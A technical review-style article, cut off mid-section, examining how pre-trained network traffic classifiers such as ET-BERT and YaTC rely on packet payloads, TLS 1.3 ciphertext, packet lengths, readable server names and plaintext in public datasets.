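# Payload Reliance in Network Traffic Classifiers When Payloads Are Encrypted or Missing

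## What traffic classifiers read and what reaches them in operation

Network traffic classification identifies which application, website, type of service or attack produced the packets crossing a network. Operators use the labels to plan capacity, prioritize video calls over file downloads and detect intrusions. *SoK*, a review of the field by Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), also mentions lawful interception. Classification used to rely on port numbers, since each kind of application had its own, and on deep packet inspection, which searches packet contents for known patterns. Both methods are now much less effective. *Talk Like a Packet* (Mayhoub, Foh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to applications sharing ports or choosing them dynamically, and to encryption hiding packet contents.

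Early machine-learning classifiers used statistics that an engineer had picked, such as packet sizes and the pauses between packets. Many newer ones use the raw bytes of the packets instead, and often most of those bytes belong to the payload, the part that carries the application's data. Researchers usually train and test these models on recordings that include the payload, but on a working network the payload is often encrypted, cut off or missing from the record. A model that depends on the payload may then do much worse than its published score. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how much models depend on it.

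### One connection, packet by packet

Take a browser that opens a website over TLS 1.3, the current version of the Transport Layer Security protocol behind "https" addresses. Every packet of the visit begins with headers, the fields that the network uses to deliver it. On an ordinary Ethernet link they come to at least 54 bytes. Ethernet takes 14. The Internet Protocol (IP, version 4) takes 20, which include the source and destination addresses and the packet's total length. TCP, the transport protocol, takes another 20 for the port numbers, some flags, and the sequence and acknowledgement numbers that keep count of the bytes sent and received. Whatever follows the TCP header is payload. All packets that pass between the same two addresses and ports under one protocol, in either direction, make up a flow. (Usage varies: Wickramasinghe and colleagues keep "flow" for one direction and call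 the two-way exchange a session.)

The first three packets are the TCP handshake, in which the client requests a connection, the server accepts, and the client confirms. These packets carry almost no payload. Wickramasinghe and colleagues put their combined size at about 162 bytes, which is three sets of headers.

The fourth packet normally carries the Client Hello, the first TLS message, which is typically around 600 bytes long. All of it is payload, but an observer can read it because the two sides do not share a key yet. It lists the ciphers the client supports and a number of extensions. One of these, the server name indication (SNI), names the host the client wants to reach. Anyone along the path can read that name unless the connection uses Encrypted Client Hello, an extension that hides it. Wickramasinghe and colleagues estimate that a classifier will usually have the server name in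 its input if it takes in more than the first 700 bytes of a flow, or at least its first four packets.

The server replies with a Server Hello, in which it picks a cipher and supplies its half of the key exchange. TLS 1.3 then encrypts the remaining handshake messages and the application's data, according to *ProtoTab* (2026). Earlier versions of TLS left the server's certificate readable. The encrypted material travels in records, each with a readable five-byte header containing the type (one byte), protocol version (two bytes) and length (two bytes). Record headers and the readable parts of the handshake are the visible payload fields, and the rest of the payload is ciphertext.

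*Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists the packets of a real connection from CSTNET-TLS 1.3, a widely used dataset of visits to 120 websites. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2022) collected the dataset between March and July 2021 and introduced it in *ET-BERT*. The published files omit the TCP handshake and the Client Hello, so the list starts at the server's reply.

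| Packet | Sender | Total bytes | Payload bytes | Visible payload fields | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server | 1,514 | 1,460 | Server Hello, Change Cipher Spec | Probably most of the payload |
| 2 | Server | 1,323 | 1,269 | Record headers at most | Nearly all |
| 3 | Client | 60 | 0 | None | None |
| 4 | Client | 118 | 64 | Change Cipher Spec (6 bytes), one record header (5) | 53 bytes |
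| 5 | Client | 146 | 92 | One record header (5 bytes) | 87 bytes |
| 6 | Client | 966 | 912 | One record header (5 bytes) | 907 bytes |

Subtracting 54 bytes of headers from the total lengths in the list gives the payload sizes. Packet 3 is a bare acknowledgement, padded to Ethernet's minimum size. Its acknowledgement number of 2,730 confirms the sum, because a client sends that number after receiving 1,460 plus 1,269 bytes. Change Cipher Spec is left over from older versions of TLS, and endpoints still send it for compatibility.

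Packet 1 has the most readable content, but even it is probably mainly ciphertext. A Server Hello of that period was seldom much longer than a hundred bytes, so the rest of the packet is likely the start of an encrypted message that continues in packet 2. In the client's last three packets, only 21 of 1,068 payload bytes are visible fields, and the other 1,047 should look random to anyone without the key. Encryption does not hide the size, direction and timing of packets, which an observer gets from the headers and the recording device's clock.

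### Why an operator may have no usable payload

Whether payloads are readable depends largely on where the traffic is recorded. Sivaroopan, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Network Traffic Generation*, point out that the contents may be readable at an end device, a proxy or an application gateway. At a router, a switch or a backbone link, they are mostly ciphertext. The usual measure of web encryption is Google's Transparency Report, which Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite. It put the share of pages that Chrome loaded over an encrypted connection at more than 93% in October 2024. That figure is two years old. It also counts only page loads in one browser, so it does not give the encrypted share of all bytes or flows on a particular network, which also carries name lookups, software updates and traffic from household devices.

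Law and cost also limit the data that reaches classifiers. Sivaroopan and colleagues note that data regulations and privacy policies restrict what operators may collect, share or analyse. Packet contents are the most sensitive part of this data. A busy link also carries far more traffic than anyone can afford to store or examine. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) describes a common solution, which is to analyse only a small portion of each flow, such as the first few packets.

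Operators can also save space, and protect privacy, by cutting every packet after its headers. Capture programs let them set how many bytes to keep per packet, and a low setting keeps the addresses, lengths and sequence numbers but discards the contents. Some public research data also takes this form. CAIDA, a research centre in California that measures the internet, publishes recordings from a backbone link between Los Angeles and San Jose as "Anonymized Two-Way Traffic Packet Header Traces".

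Many networks do not keep packets. Their routers export flow records in a format such as NetFlow, which Cisco developed, or IPFIX, the internet standard based on it. Each record summarizes one flow, typically listing its addresses, ports, protocol, packet and byte counts, and start and end times. Monitoring software such as Zeek inspects traffic as it passes and logs more detail than a flow record, such as web addresses and content types, where it can read them. Sivaroopan and colleagues report that it typically does not retain full payloads.

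Encryption, truncation and flow records affect a byte-level model differently. Encryption replaces the payload in the model's input with ciphertext, which the model cannot interpret. Truncation leaves those positions empty, although the IP header still records the packet's original length. A flow record contains no packet bytes, so a byte-level model cannot run on it.

### Training and scoring

Labelled traffic is scarce because somebody has to know which application produced each flow. Pre-training reduces the need for labels. Developers first train a neural network on a task whose answers come from the unlabelled traffic itself, usually predicting parts of the input that have been hidden. Lin and colleagues trained their model ET-BERT this way on about 30 gigabytes of traffic, hiding 15% of the input units at a time. The resulting encoder turns a packet or a flow into an embedding, a list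 of numbers (768 in ET-BERT) that should place similar traffic close together. For a particular task, developers then put a small classifier, called the head, on top of the encoder and train it on labelled examples.

During that second stage, researchers can freeze the encoder and train only the head, so the score reflects what pre-training put into the embedding. They can also fine-tune the encoder, updating its weights along with the head's on the labelled examples. Fine-tuning mostly gives higher scores, but with a lot of labelled data it can overwrite what the encoder learned in pre-training, a risk that Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*. A frozen encoder can therefore reveal a dependence on payloads that pre-training created, but a fine-tuned one may have gained new dependences or lost old ones, so results from one setting do not carry over to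 the other.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but stops doing so when the model is in use. *ShortcutCatcher* (2026), by Zhao, Boffa and colleagues from the same group in Turin, gives timestamp patterns, IP addresses, measurement artefacts and operating system quirks as examples. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where the model will operate. For example, the server name is a good clue on a network where clients send it unencrypted, but it is a shortcut if the model will run on a network where they encrypt it.

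Some shortcuts come from how researchers split their data. Each side of a TCP connection starts its sequence numbers at a random value and counts upwards, so packets of the same flow have numbers in the same narrow range. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the sequence and acknowledgement numbers together act as a hidden flow label of roughly 64 bits. If researchers randomly assign packets to training and test data, a model can use these numbers to match a test packet to its flow and copy the label it saw in training, without learning anything about the application. A per-flow split prevents this by keeping all packets of a flow in either the training or the test data. It does not remove every overlap, since both sets may still come from the same machines in the same weeks.

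The usual score is Macro-F1. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of samples labelled as that class that belong to it, and recall $R$ is the share of the class's samples that the model finds. The F1 score combines them as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, and Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. With 950 flows of ordinary browsing and 50 of malware, a model that labels every flow as browsing has an accuracy of 95%. Its F1 is 0.97 for browsing and 0 for malware, so its Macro-F1 is only 0.49. According to Zhao and colleagues, the developers of YaTC, NetMamba and netFound, three of the four models described next, reported micro-F1 instead, which gives more weight to common classes. Their original scores are not directly comparable with the Macro-F1 values in later studies.

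### What four pre-trained models take as input

Most of the evidence on payload dependence concerns four models. They differ a good deal in what they take from a packet.

| Model | Packets per sample | From the headers | From the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 1, or 5 consecutive | Accounts differ | Leading bytes |
| YaTC | 5 | 80 bytes per packet, with ports set to zero and addresses randomised | 240 bytes per packet |
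| NetMamba | 5 | Header bytes, with ports and addresses set to zero | About three quarters of the input |
| netFound | Up to 60 or 72 | Selected fields, without addresses and ports | First 12 bytes per packet |

ET-BERT borrows its design from BERT, a language model, and treats overlapping pairs of neighbouring bytes as words, so the bytes a, b and c become ab and bc. Each byte has 256 possible values, which gives a vocabulary of 65,536 pairs, and the model accepts up to 512 pairs at once. For single packets, the input is the first 128 bytes, according to the survey by Wickramasinghe and colleagues.

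*Yet Another Traffic Classifier* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes YaTC, which represents a flow as an image of 40 by 40 bytes. The image holds five packets of eight rows each. Two rows (80 bytes) hold a packet's IP and TCP headers, including their optional parts, and the other six hold the first 240 bytes of its payload. YaTC cuts longer payloads and pads shorter ones with zeros. These fixed proportions are meant to stop one long packet from taking space from the others. Payload takes up 1,200 of the 1,600 bytes, so if a capture has no payloads, three quarters of the image is blank. Even when payloads are present, the server name in a 600-byte Client Hello may fall outside the first 240 bytes, depending on the order in which the client writes its extensions.

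NetMamba uses a similar picture-like layout but a different kind of network, Mamba, which processes its input as a sequence. Beltiukov and colleagues count 75% of NetMamba's input units as payload, the same share as in YaTC. Zhao and colleagues prepared the data for both models in the same way.

netFound is the odd one out. It splits the headers into their actual fields, such as packet length and the limit on the number of routers a packet may cross. To these it adds information about the flow, including the direction of packets and the time between them. Of the payload it takes only the first 12 bytes, by the account of Zhao and colleagues. Beltiukov and colleagues count a third of its input units as payload, which fits if each unit covers two bytes and each packet yields eighteen units. The two groups disagree on the maximum number of packets, 72 against 60, but that matters little here.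 Twelve bytes do not reach far into a TLS message. In a Client Hello they cover the record header, the type and length of the message, a version number and one byte of a random value, and stop well before the server name. When a packet starts with an encrypted record, five of the twelve are the record header and seven are ciphertext. When a packet only continues an encrypted record that an earlier packet began, all twelve are ciphertext.

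### Two accounts of ET-BERT

Papers disagree about what ET-BERT reads. Beltiukov and colleagues describe it as a payload-only model. In their experiments, changes to header fields affected 0% of its input units, and changes to the payload affected 100%. Lin and colleagues, who developed ET-BERT, likewise write that it "learns contextual relationships on ciphertext without relying on any plaintext fields".

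Their description of the data preparation suggests the opposite. It says they removed only the Ethernet header, the IP header and the TCP ports. The ports take up four of the 20 bytes in a basic TCP header. The other 16 hold the sequence and acknowledgement numbers, the flags, the window size (how much data the receiver will accept), a checksum and a little-used pointer. Any TCP options, such as the timestamps that many systems add, also remain. Zhao and colleagues prepared their data in the same way, and one of their experiments shows that the resulting model reads the header. On a packet-level task with the 120 websites of CSTNET-TLS 1.3, with packets split at random, their fine-tuned ET-BERT reached an accuracy of 97.4%. Accuracy fell to 19.5% when they replaced the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets with random values. This change would not have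 affected a model that saw only the payload.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues agree with this reading, listing both the transport header and the payload among ET-BERT's inputs. Liu and colleagues ran the model both with and without masking addresses and ports. Leaving those fields unmasked raised its Macro-F1 on the same websites from 60.04% to 85.23%, this time on whole flows and with a per-flow split. The literature therefore uses the name ET-BERT for models with at least three different inputs.

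The ET-BERT developers' own account of their data preparation is the best evidence about the original model, and it suggests that the model reads part of the TCP header. It is less clear what input Beltiukov and colleagues gave their version. They state that they kept each model's original data processing. If so, some of the bytes they counted as payload were TCP header: at least 16 bytes in a 128-byte window, and all of them in a bare acknowledgement. If ET-BERT reacted strongly when they changed the "payload", changed sequence numbers may be part of the reason. In Zhao and colleagues' work, by contrast, ET-BERT can still use sequence numbers and flags when the payload is removed.

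## What can be learned from an encrypted payload

Most of the payload on a modern connection is ciphertext, which should look random without the key and so be of little use to a classifier. Several developers of traffic classifiers have nonetheless argued that their models find patterns in it. If they are right, payloads stay useful no matter how much of them is encrypted. Otherwise, whatever a model gains from the payload must come from its unencrypted fields or its length.

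### Why encryption hides content but not length

TLS 1.3 uses authenticated encryption, which hides the data and also lets the receiver detect tampering. The usual ciphers are AES-GCM, with either of two key sizes, and ChaCha20-Poly1305. Each generates a keystream, a run of bytes that depends on the key and on a number, the nonce, that changes with every record. The sender combines each byte of data with one byte of keystream by exclusive-or, which flips the data's bits wherever the keystream has a one. If the keystream byte is equally likely to take any of its 256 values, then so is the ciphertext byte $c$, whatever the data byte $m$ was:

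$$P(c) = \sum_{m} P(m)\cdot\frac{1}{256} = \frac{1}{256}$$

A real keystream is only pseudorandom, since the cipher computes it from a short key, but no known practical test distinguishes it from a random one. Because the nonce changes, the same message sent twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts. Wickramasinghe and colleagues stress this property, which prevents a model from learning the most obvious pattern, a recurring string of bytes that indicates recurring content.

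Exclusive-or does not change the length of the data. TLS 1.3 then adds one byte for the type of content and a 16-byte tag for the tamper check, so the ciphertext in a record is 17 bytes longer than the content plus any padding. An observer can use this to infer what a record contains without decrypting it. In the CSTNET-TLS 1.3 connection described earlier, the fourth packet had a record with 53 bytes of ciphertext. Subtracting 17 leaves 36, which is the size of the message that ends the client's handshake when the connection uses a 256-bit hash. The next two packets held 70 and 890 bytes of content if the client added no padding, and the larger one probably contains the browser's request for the page.

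Wickramasinghe and colleagues quote the 2018 standard: "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits", although either side may pad its records. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) has since replaced that edition. Support for padding varies. GnuTLS, a TLS library, lets programmers choose the padding for each message, but its developers warn that processing time can still reveal the true length. The Linux kernel's TLS code had no padding in March 2026, according to a proposal to add it, quoted by Kicinski (2026) on the kernel's mailing list.

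### The claim that ciphers are imperfectly random

Lin and colleagues attributed ET-BERT's results to "the imperfect randomness of the ciphers of encrypted payloads". Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite seven papers that make this assumption. To support it, Lin and colleagues ran 15 statistical tests on the output of five ciphers (AES in two modes, ChaCha20, RC4 and 3DES) and reported the 75 p-values. They took a p-value of 1 to mean perfect randomness. None of the values reached 1, so they concluded that none of the five ciphers produces perfectly random output.

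This misreads the p-value, which in such a test is the probability that a truly random sequence would look at least as irregular as the one under test. Random data therefore gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fourmilab's *HotBits Pseudorandom Generator*, a page of published test results, warns that values close to one are as suspicious as values close to zero. Testers often reject a sequence when its p-value is below 0.01. *Statistical tests for TRNG* (2022), a set of lecture slides from TU Graz, explains that this threshold is also the rate at which truly random data fails.

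By that standard, the 75 values look like those random data would produce. One is below 0.01 (RC4, at 0.0096) and four are below 0.05, compared with 0.75 and 3.75 expected by chance. Their average is 0.51, compared with an expected 0.50.

Good p-values do not prove that a cipher is secure, either. In *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) describe the best-known set of randomness tests, which has the same 15 kinds, and caution that statistical testing cannot replace cryptanalysis. The better reason to doubt that a model can sort AES-GCM ciphertext by application from the byte values alone is that its success would reveal a weakness in a cipher that cryptographers have attacked for about twenty years.

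RC4's output, by contrast, has real biases, and the internet's standards body banned it from TLS in 2015. Lin and colleagues pointed out that ET-BERT reached an F1 of about 99% on older datasets in which some connections use RC4 or 3DES. But most sessions in those datasets are not encrypted at all, which is a much simpler explanation for the high score. ET-BERT also scored 97.4% on CSTNET-TLS 1.3, which has only modern ciphers, so any weakness in RC4 and 3DES would account for less than two points.

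### Measuring the dependence between bytes

Liu and colleagues looked for patterns more directly, with two measures from information theory. The first is entropy, which is highest when all byte values are equally common:

$$H_0 = -\sum_{x} P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of bytes that have the value $x$. With 256 possible values the maximum is 8 bits. Entropy ignores the order of the bytes, so they also computed the mutual information between bytes that are $k$ positions apart:

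$$I_k = \sum_{u,v} P_k(u,v)\,\log_2\frac{P_k(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

$P_k(u,v)$ is the share of such pairs in which the first byte is $u$ and the second is $v$. The fraction compares this with the share expected if the two bytes were independent. If they are, every logarithm is zero and so is the sum.

For a small example, take a long sequence of the symbols A and B in which each symbol repeats the previous one three times out of four. A and B are equally common, so the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two symbols, and it cannot distinguish this sequence from coin flips. The pairs tell a different story. AA and BB each make up 3/8 of neighbouring pairs, and AB and BA each make up 1/8, whereas coin flips would give 1/4 for all four:

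$$I_1 = 2\cdot\tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\frac{3/8}{1/4} + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\frac{1/8}{1/4} \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

Two positions apart, the symbols match only five times out of eight, and the mutual information drops to 0.05 bits.

Liu and colleagues applied both measures to CSTNET-TLS 1.3 and to two parts of the older ISCX collection, one with a VPN and one without, after removing the unencrypted flows from ISCX. Entropy was 7.97 bits for CSTNET and for the ISCX traffic without a VPN, and 7.95 bits for the ISCX traffic with a VPN. These values are very close to random, but they cover the whole payload, including the visible fields, and a small readable part barely lowers entropy. If 2% of all bytes were always zero and the rest were perfectly random, the entropy would still be 7.97 bits. The visible fields also made up about 2% of the payload in the client's last three packets of the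 example connection.

The mutual information is more informative because it was computed separately for ciphertext and for visible fields. It stayed near zero in ciphertext at every distance measured, but was clearly higher in the visible fields, where it peaked between neighbouring bytes and mostly fell as the distance grew, much as in the A and B example. This is unsurprising given the format of TLS, in which a record of application data starts with the byte 23 and the next two bytes are always 3 and 3.

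The published mutual information curves come without exact values or any mention of a correction for sample size. Estimates from a limited sample come out too high, because chance makes some byte pairs more common than others. For independent bytes, the excess is roughly 47,000 divided by the number of pairs, which is 0.05 bits for a million pairs and 0.0005 bits for a hundred million. *Inevitability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage in the Multi-Class Setting* (2026), which estimates how much packet timing and direction reveal about the website, uses a standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction. Without it, a slightly positive value in ciphertext could be this excess. The excess could also raise the values for the visible fields, which contain far fewer bytes. But CSTNET has 12 million packets, so the excess there is probably much too small to explain the gap between the two curves.

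Bytes can also depend on one another without carrying information about the label. The version bytes in a record header, for example, are predictable but the same for every website. The useful fields differ between servers, such as the cipher the server picks, the number of extensions in its reply and the type of key exchange. When Liu and colleagues shuffled only the payload of the first packet, which contains the server's reply, their model's accuracy fell from 90% to 61%, which is some evidence that such fields matter. The corresponding test for ciphertext is to train a classifier on ciphertext alone.

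### Training on ciphertext alone

Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran this test on ET-BERT and YaTC, whose developers had suggested that the models can exploit patterns in encrypted payloads. They used ten randomly chosen websites from CSTNET-TLS 1.3 and ten from CipherSpectrum, a dataset they recorded in early 2024 with equal numbers of sessions for each of the three TLS 1.3 ciphers. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.10. They removed the headers and every readable part of the payload, and excluded sampling methods that always start with a connection's first packets, because those packets include the handshake. The six remaining methods, which ranged from sampling single packets to sampling groups of packets from a session, gave twelve results per model for each test across the two datasets.

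In the first test, the researchers gave the models the real ciphertext. In the second, they set every ciphertext byte to 255, which preserved only the length. In the third, they replaced the ciphertext with random bytes unrelated to the website. They trained each model from scratch for every test so that it could learn from whatever information the input contained. Two further tests shortened the constant-byte input by 25% and 50%.

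| Input | What it can reveal | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ciphertext | Length, and any pattern in the bytes | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Constant bytes | Length | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Random bytes | Length | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Constant bytes, cut by 25% | Length, up to a lower limit | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Constant bytes, cut by 50% | Length, up to a still lower limit | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The most important comparison is between real ciphertext and random bytes, because replacing the ciphertext would lower accuracy if it contained a pattern that the models could use. The average accuracies did not change, and the two accuracies differed by no more than 0.02 in each of the 24 pairs of results. Ciphertext was therefore no more useful to these two models than random bytes.

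YaTC still did much better than guessing, even on random bytes, and only payload length can explain this. In the model's image-like input, a short payload ends in a black area of padding and a long one does not. Constant bytes appear as a white block against the black, so the edge is easy to find. Ciphertext appears as speckles that differ in every sample, so the model has to learn to ignore them and may waste some of its capacity memorizing them. This explains the odd result that YaTC improves from 0.30 to 0.39 when constant bytes replace the ciphertext. Wickramasinghe and colleagues give essentially the same explanation, that blanking removes noise and YaTC's layout preserves the boundaries between packets.

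They attribute ET-BERT's failure to its treatment of traffic as one unbroken string of tokens, without packet boundaries. That is plausible, but ET-BERT also received at most 128 bytes of a single packet, while YaTC received 1,600 bytes, enough for a full-size packet. Payloads of 300 and 1,400 bytes look equally long when cut to 128 bytes, so ET-BERT's result is weak evidence about whether a model of its type could use length if it received more bytes.

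Cutting YaTC's input has a similar effect, since payloads that fill the shortened window all appear to be the same length. The loss of accuracy depends on which lengths help distinguish the classes. On single packets from CSTNET, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.24 when the window was cut from 1,600 to 1,200 bytes, and only to 0.22 after the second cut. The sites in that dataset probably differed mainly in their largest packets. On single packets from CipherSpectrum, the same cuts lowered accuracy only from 0.36 to 0.34 and then 0.31.

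### How much length can reveal

Packet lengths can reveal more than YaTC's accuracy of 0.39 suggests. YaTC reached that score from the shape of a few payloads, and other models do much better when they get the lengths as numbers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic-MoE*, grouped the CipherSpectrum websites into ten kinds of service and compared several classifiers on them. FS-Net, which uses only the sequence of packet lengths, reached an accuracy of 0.87. The two scores are not directly comparable because the ciphertext tests used different classes. Still, FS-Net gets the lengths over a longer stretch of the connection, including the encrypted part of the handshake, where the size of the server's certificate differs from site to site.

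Theory also predicts that lengths will reveal some information. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) proves that if different activities produce different traffic patterns, and the observer keeps details such as packet length, timing and direction, then the observations must carry some information about the activity. The proof establishes only that the amount is greater than zero, so experiments are needed to measure how much a classifier gains.

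Traffic-MoE, the model that Zhou and colleagues propose, reads both lengths and payload. For each of up to ten packets, it takes 11 bytes of header and timing information and the first 40 bytes of the payload. When they masked the payload of packets carrying application data, Macro-F1 on CipherSpectrum went from 0.931 to 0.930. When they masked the length instead, it fell to 0.50. The payload result agrees with the ciphertext tests, and it comes from a third model that had all its other inputs as well as ciphertext.

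That second figure needs some caution. Masking only the handshake payload lowered Macro-F1 to 0.64, yet a version with no payload at all scored 0.92, even though removing less should not hurt more. Perhaps the model was retrained for one experiment and not for the other. If so, the drop to 0.50 may partly reflect a kind of input the model had never seen. FS-Net was trained on lengths from the start, so its score does not have this problem.

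Payload length is a useful signal, but a model can get it from the length field in the IP header without seeing the payload. The record headers inside the payload also give the sizes of individual TLS records, which can span several packets, but an observer can often estimate these sizes by adding up packet lengths. Only the visible fields of the handshake contain readable information that is absent from the packet headers.

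The cryptographic argument and all the measurements indicate that the byte values of modern ciphertext contain no pattern a classifier could learn. The ciphertext tests alone would not establish this, because the two models tested could have missed a pattern. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also report no margins of error, so their tests could have missed an effect of a percentage point or less. Their conclusion is convincing mainly because the design of the ciphers predicts it. It applies only to current ciphers, not to RC4.

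The results for length are less certain. All six sampling methods in the ciphertext tests can take several samples from one session, so samples from the same session may be in both the training and test data. YaTC could then have recognized the typical lengths of a session, and 0.39 would be too high. On the other hand, ten websites and a handful of packets per sample may be too narrow a test to show how well length can identify a website. With 120 websites, more of them would have pages of similar size, but a model that followed the whole connection would also have many more lengths to tell them apart.

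## How training leads models to depend on payloads

The byte values of modern ciphertext contain nothing a classifier can use, so a model that depends on payload content must have learned from readable bytes. Training encourages this because it adjusts the model's weights in whichever direction reduces the error on the training examples, and a readable host name reduces that error just as well as a lasting property of the application. Training does not account for whether the name will still be readable on the network where the model runs. How much a model learns to use payloads therefore depends on the dataset, labels and pre-training task its developers choose, and on which header fields they leave in.

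### Plaintext in public datasets

Several datasets that researchers use to test "encrypted traffic classification" consist largely of unencrypted sessions. Wickramasinghe and colleagues checked five of them with Tshark, the command-line version of the packet analyser Wireshark. They split every capture file into TCP and UDP sessions, then checked the TCP sessions for TLS and the UDP sessions for QUIC or DTLS (a version of TLS for UDP). They counted sessions without these encryption protocols as unencrypted.

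| Dataset | Traffic | Sessions counted as unencrypted |
|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN2016 | Chat, email, streaming and other services, with and without a VPN | 98.9% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | Ten kinds of malware and ten ordinary applications | 94.7% |
| ISCXTor2016 | Applications with and without the Tor anonymity network | 89.3% |
| Cross-Platform | Android and iOS apps | 69.7% |
| CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | Visits to 120 websites | None |

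These percentages probably overstate the amount of plaintext, partly because the list of protocols is short. An SSH session is encrypted but contains no TLS, so it counts as unencrypted. The same may be true of applications with proprietary encryption and of VPN tunnels with their own message format. The tunnels matter most for ISCXVPN2016. Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe the unencrypted category as sessions that are either in plaintext or unrelated to encryption protocols, but they treat it as plaintext in their conclusions.

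The second reason is that they counted sessions, which vary enormously in size. Looking up a domain name takes two small packets and counts as one session, as does an hour of video. Liu and colleagues removed the plaintext flows from their copy of the Tor data and still had 1,846,917 of 1,854,409 packets, or 99.6%. Those packets belonged to just 68 flows, about 27,000 packets each. If the 68 flows had been 11% of all sessions, as in the audit, the remaining 570 or so would have had about 13 packets each. So a dataset can be almost entirely plaintext by one count and almost entirely encrypted by the other. (The two groups may not have used the same part of the dataset. There is also something odd in the second count: the entropy of the payload rose from 4.43 to 7.99 bits after the filtering, which would require the discarded 0.4% of packets to have held at least 44% of the payload bytes.)

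The share of sessions is the better guide to a flow classifier's training data, because each flow counts as one example regardless of length, while the share of packets is better for a packet classifier. Neither matches the training data exactly, because developers filter the traffic first. According to Zhao and colleagues, about 5% of the packets in the ISCX data and 10% in USTC-TFC2016 come from protocols unrelated to the classes, such as those that assign addresses on a local network. Only some developers remove these packets.

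Even with these reservations, a lot of readable application data remains, and it makes classification easy. An unencrypted web request normally contains the names of the host and the software that sent the request. A model that learns to recognize those strings can score close to 100% on test data from the same collection, but the strings disappear once the application switches to TLS. Lin and colleagues noted that the malicious traffic in USTC-TFC2016 contains unencrypted application data that other models could exploit, but their own model, ET-BERT, could exploit it too.

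The same traffic also goes into pre-training. ET-BERT's 30 gigabytes of pre-training data included HTTP and FTP, which are unencrypted. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a version of NetMamba on six public datasets, five of which come from the first four collections in the table. An encoder can therefore learn to rely on readable payloads before it is trained on any labels, and developers who later fine-tune it on purely encrypted traffic may not know this.

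### Server names as labels and as inputs

Even in fully encrypted datasets, the server name in the Client Hello is readable, and reading it is the easiest way to label a connection with its website. Lin and colleagues labelled CSTNET-TLS 1.3 this way, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues did the same for CipherSpectrum. If the server name stays in the model's input, the input contains the label.

How much of the Client Hello a model's input includes depends on how many bytes the model takes from each connection. The TCP handshake and the headers of the fourth packet take up the first 216 bytes, so a 600-byte Client Hello ends at byte 816. The 700-byte rule of thumb from Wickramasinghe and colleagues covers the first 484 bytes of that message, or about four fifths. The most common window in the studies they reviewed, 784 bytes, covers nearly all of it.

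This count assumes packets without TCP options. With the options that Linux typically sends, the handshake grows to 214 bytes and the fourth packet's headers to 66, so a 784-byte window reaches 504 bytes into the message. The name is still likely, but no longer certain, to be within the window, because browsers put it in different places. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found it earlier in the message in Firefox than in Chromium.

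To measure the effect, they retrained ET-BERT and YaTC on ten CipherSpectrum websites with the name replaced by random bytes, and compared them with models trained on the same data with the name intact. In both cases, they also replaced addresses and ports with random values. Averaged over six ways of sampling the start of a connection, YaTC's accuracy fell from 0.44 to 0.38 and ET-BERT's from 0.17 to 0.16. They could not run the test on CSTNET because its public files lack the Client Hello.

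They attribute the small effect to the varying position of the name, which a fixed window may miss, and to ET-BERT's short 640-byte inputs. The individual results suggest a simpler reason for ET-BERT. In five of the six settings, its accuracy was already between 0.08 and 0.12, no better than guessing among ten sites, so it had little room to fall. In the sixth, it fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

YaTC's result is more surprising. In two of the settings, it received the first 1,600 bytes of a two-way connection, which by the count above should include the whole Client Hello wherever the name is. A model that had learned to read the name would have been right almost every time, since the name is the label, but YaTC's accuracy was 0.36 in both settings. When random bytes replaced the name, accuracy fell to 0.34 in one setting and 0.29 in the other. The model therefore used the name a little but mostly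 failed to read it, probably because YaTC processes its input in fixed patches, and a name that moves by even one byte produces different patches. The random bytes left the length of the name unchanged, and length is a clue to the site.

In this experiment, which covered two model designs and ten websites, having a name in the input did not guarantee that a model would rely on it. The same may not be true of a model that finds fields by parsing the protocol, or one trained on far more data.

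Researchers still label traffic using readable fields. Liu and colleagues tested their model on a private dataset with 165 applications, recorded between March 2025 and March 2026. They derived the labels from plaintext information, removed the packet headers and kept the payloads. In describing the preprocessing, they do not mention removing the fields that supplied the labels. If the model's input included those fields, they may have contributed to its 94.5% accuracy.

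### Pre-training on hidden payload bytes

Most pre-trained traffic models learn by filling in gaps. Of the 15% of input units that ET-BERT's training program randomly selects, it replaces 80% with a mask symbol and 10% with random units, and leaves the remaining 10% as they are. The model then has to predict the original units from the rest of the input. If $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are the selected units and $\bar X$ is the altered input, the loss is

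$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(t_i \mid \bar X)$$

The loss is small when the model gives the correct units a high probability. Predicting missing units works for language because the surrounding words narrow down the missing one. It also works for visible payload fields, such as a TLS record's version number, where the neighbouring bytes practically determine a missing byte.

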